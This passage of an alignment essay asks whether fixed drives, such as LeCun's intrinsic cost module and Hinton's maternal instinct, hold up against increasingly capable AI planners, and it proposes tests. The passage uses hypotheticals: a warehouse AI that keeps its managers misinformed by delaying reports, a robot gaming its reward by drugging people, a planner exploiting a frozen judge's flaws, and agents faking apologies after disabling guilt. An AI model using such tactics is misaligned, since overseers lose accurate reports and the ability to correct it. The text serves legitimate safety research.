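An AI that runs a warehouse, for example, might have to clear a backlog by Friday. It has an aversion to deception, so it drops any thought of misleading its managers. But it notices that work stops for half a day whenever they read about a delay, so it moves the weekly report to Saturday. It also answers their questions more briefly, to save time. Neither step looks like deception, but the managers wrongly believe that everything is on schedule, which helps the AI finish. In Soares's view, the managers' false belief really would be useful to the AI, with or without the aversion.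 A system that is good at discovering what is useful will therefore keep finding ways to produce such beliefs.

People also work around their own aversions. A car dealer who hates lying may tell a customer that the last owner was very careful, and not mention the three owners before that. The dealer's aversion is to saying false things, so it doesn't prevent misleading the customer to sell the car.

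But a dealer who wanted the customer to know what they were buying would mention the other owners. If the warehouse AI wanted its managers to be well informed, it would see the late report as a failure and use the same general skill to correct it. Soares's argument is therefore strong against an aversion added to a learner that wants something else, but much weaker against a drive that has become one of the learner's own goals. It is also a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often a trained system would behave this way.

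### What to put in the module

Byrnes raises an earlier difficulty, that nobody knows how to write down a suitable drive. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that some of LeCun's suggested drives work against human control. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure people can't withhold its electricity. A curious one has a reason to escape people who give it nothing interesting to do. Designers could leave out hunger, but Byrnes thinks the system may be unable to learn without curiosity. Treating the robot kindly might not help either. Byrnes notes that sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity but do not reliably repay kindness.

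LeCun's social drives are supposed to balance these, but the 2022 paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore guesses how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

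Such a robot might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin. They would be nearby, apparently joyful and free of pain, and they might thank it for the drug. Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would certainly do this, since he doesn't seek out heroin himself, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

In a subtler failure, the robot finds that it enjoys videos of happy people, because they also trigger the frozen network. It starts making its own videos and discovers that certain odd textures make them far more pleasing. The textures exploit a flaw in the network. This is capture, and freezing the network makes it worse because nothing will ever correct the flaw.

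Byrnes is criticising his own reconstruction, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. The module in LeCun's design also receives the robot's interpretation of a scene, which might distinguish a film from a person. But the robot learns that interpretation, so the fixed module would depend on input from a part that keeps changing. LeCun also says the discomfort score can help train the other modules, including perception. If engineers used it that way without a strong check on accuracy, training might favour a robot that failed to notice people in pain.

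### A small judge and a capable planner

In all three proposals, a simple fixed module has to assess a learner that may become far more capable than the module. A better planner can make the module less reliable without trying to deceive it, simply by considering more plans. Suppose the module fails to detect the harm in one in every 100 harmful plans. A planner that considers ten harmful plans has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that the module would pass. With 100 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100 per cent. These figures assume that the module's mistakes are independent and that the harmful plans would otherwise score well.

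*Towards Safe World Models* describes some evidence that planners are drawn to errors in this way. It also separates two failures that need different remedies. A system may assign no cost to a certain harm, or it may assign the right cost but predict less harm than will occur. Either failure can occur even when the system meets an internal limit.

The human brain is an encouraging example because its small steering regions still have a lot of influence. One reason may be that people seldom devote themselves to fooling those regions, for example by designing shapes that evade their own spider detector. But chemists and food companies have spent decades finding substances that trigger hunger and pleasure, so this protection weakens when many people work on the problem. An AI might do as much research alone, and its abilities could grow for years while the steering module stayed the same.

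But a more intelligent learner won't necessarily work around a simple fixed drive. A smoke alarm can be effective even in a brilliant chef's kitchen, because smoke is hard to hide and the chef doesn't want a fire. If the alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, though, the chef may take out the battery. A fixed drive likewise has a better chance of working if it responds to something hard to fake, seldom misfires, and protects something the learner also wants.

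### How a drive might last

One reply to these objections is that a drive present from the start would influence which goals the learner forms. A child who has always disliked seeing others hurt, for example, may never come to want things that require hurting them. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly imagine a learner that already wants something and then meets an obstacle. In LeCun's design, however, every goal the agent acquires comes from predicting its intrinsic cost, so the drive may have no earlier goal to obstruct.

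This is a good reply to the claim that an aversion leaves the goal intact, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because a drive that responds to smiles will shape goals about smiles. The reply also fits LeCun's proposal better than it fits today's language models, which learn a great deal about human goals from text before developers add anything of their own.

Another reply is that human compassion often survives reflection. Most people who learn that their love for their children evolved don't love them any less, and some extend their concern to strangers or animals. This suggests that a learner can understand a drive without rejecting it. But compassion also gives way under pressure. In the nineteenth century, European parents left tens of thousands of babies a year at foundling homes, often because of poverty or shame. Mothers and babies also belong to the same species, unlike AIs and humans.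 And no mother has had a reliable way to delete her instincts, so we don't know how many would.

Designers could also use the signal to assess plans before the learner acts, as LeCun does. Like the observation-utility agents described earlier, his agent judges a plan to disconnect its cost module by the module's present standards. But the agent's critic learns to predict the module's future output. If a fault once made the cost fall to zero, the critic could learn to favour that fault. The agent also turns practised plans into quick reactions, which run without using the cost module.

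Tests with current AI agents suggest that checking predictions improves safety only sometimes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Letting predictions constrain the agents' actions could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings. These constraints could also reduce how many tasks the agents completed, and they required much more computation.

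If a fixed judge falls behind the learner, designers could let the judge learn too. It could use the learner's own concepts, so that a drive to protect people would improve as the learner came to understand what harms them. But such a judge can also learn the wrong thing, and the learner supplies much of what the judge learns from. LeCun made the intrinsic cost unchangeable to avoid this kind of drift. Unlike evolution, though, developers can watch a system and correct it often, so they don't have to choose permanently between a judge that never changes and one that changes freely.

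Hinton relies on the learner endorsing its own drive, which would help the most if it worked. A learner that cared about people would use its intelligence to protect that drive, so the mismatch in ability would become an advantage. But reflective stability, the tendency to keep goals one endorses, protects bad goals as well as good ones. An AI with the smothering kind of care that worries Christian would defend it just as firmly, and would see the people trying to correct it as a parent sees children who don't want their vaccinations.

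### What would count as success

LeCun's proposal mainly challenges the fourth of the five premises in the first section, that a way around the signal is within reach. It may also weaken the first premise, that the learner's goals differ from what the signal favours, because the signal exists before the learner forms its goals. Researchers could test the proposal by building a small version and giving its planner steadily more time and skill, along with control over the weights and some influence over its own perception. They would then compare the discomfort the module reported with the harm outside observers measured. If both stayed low as the planner improved, the design would be working. If reported discomfort kept falling while measured harm rose, the planner would have found a way around the module, whether or not it had searched for one.

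Hinton's proposal challenges the fifth premise, that nothing in the learner wants the signal kept. An AI's statement that it would keep its maternal instinct wouldn't be enough to show that it wants to, since training could easily produce that answer. Researchers could instead adapt the late-button experiment proposed earlier for reinforcement learners. They could give the AI work that the instinct makes harder and a switch that removes the instinct, then vary what the AI believes would happen to people afterwards. An AI with the maternal care Hinton describes should refuse the switch if it thinks people would suffer, and be more willing to use it if it is sure that someone else would look after them equally well. An AI that refused in both cases might only be protecting its present settings.

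The guilt simulations challenge the fourth premise in another way, by putting agents without guilt at a disadvantage. The obvious next experiment would use agents that can plan, secretly switch off their guilt, and fake an apology. Researchers could then make the faking gradually harder to detect. If agents switched off their guilt as soon as nobody could tell, they had kept it only because they needed it to find partners. If some left it on, those agents would have to have some other motive for keeping it.
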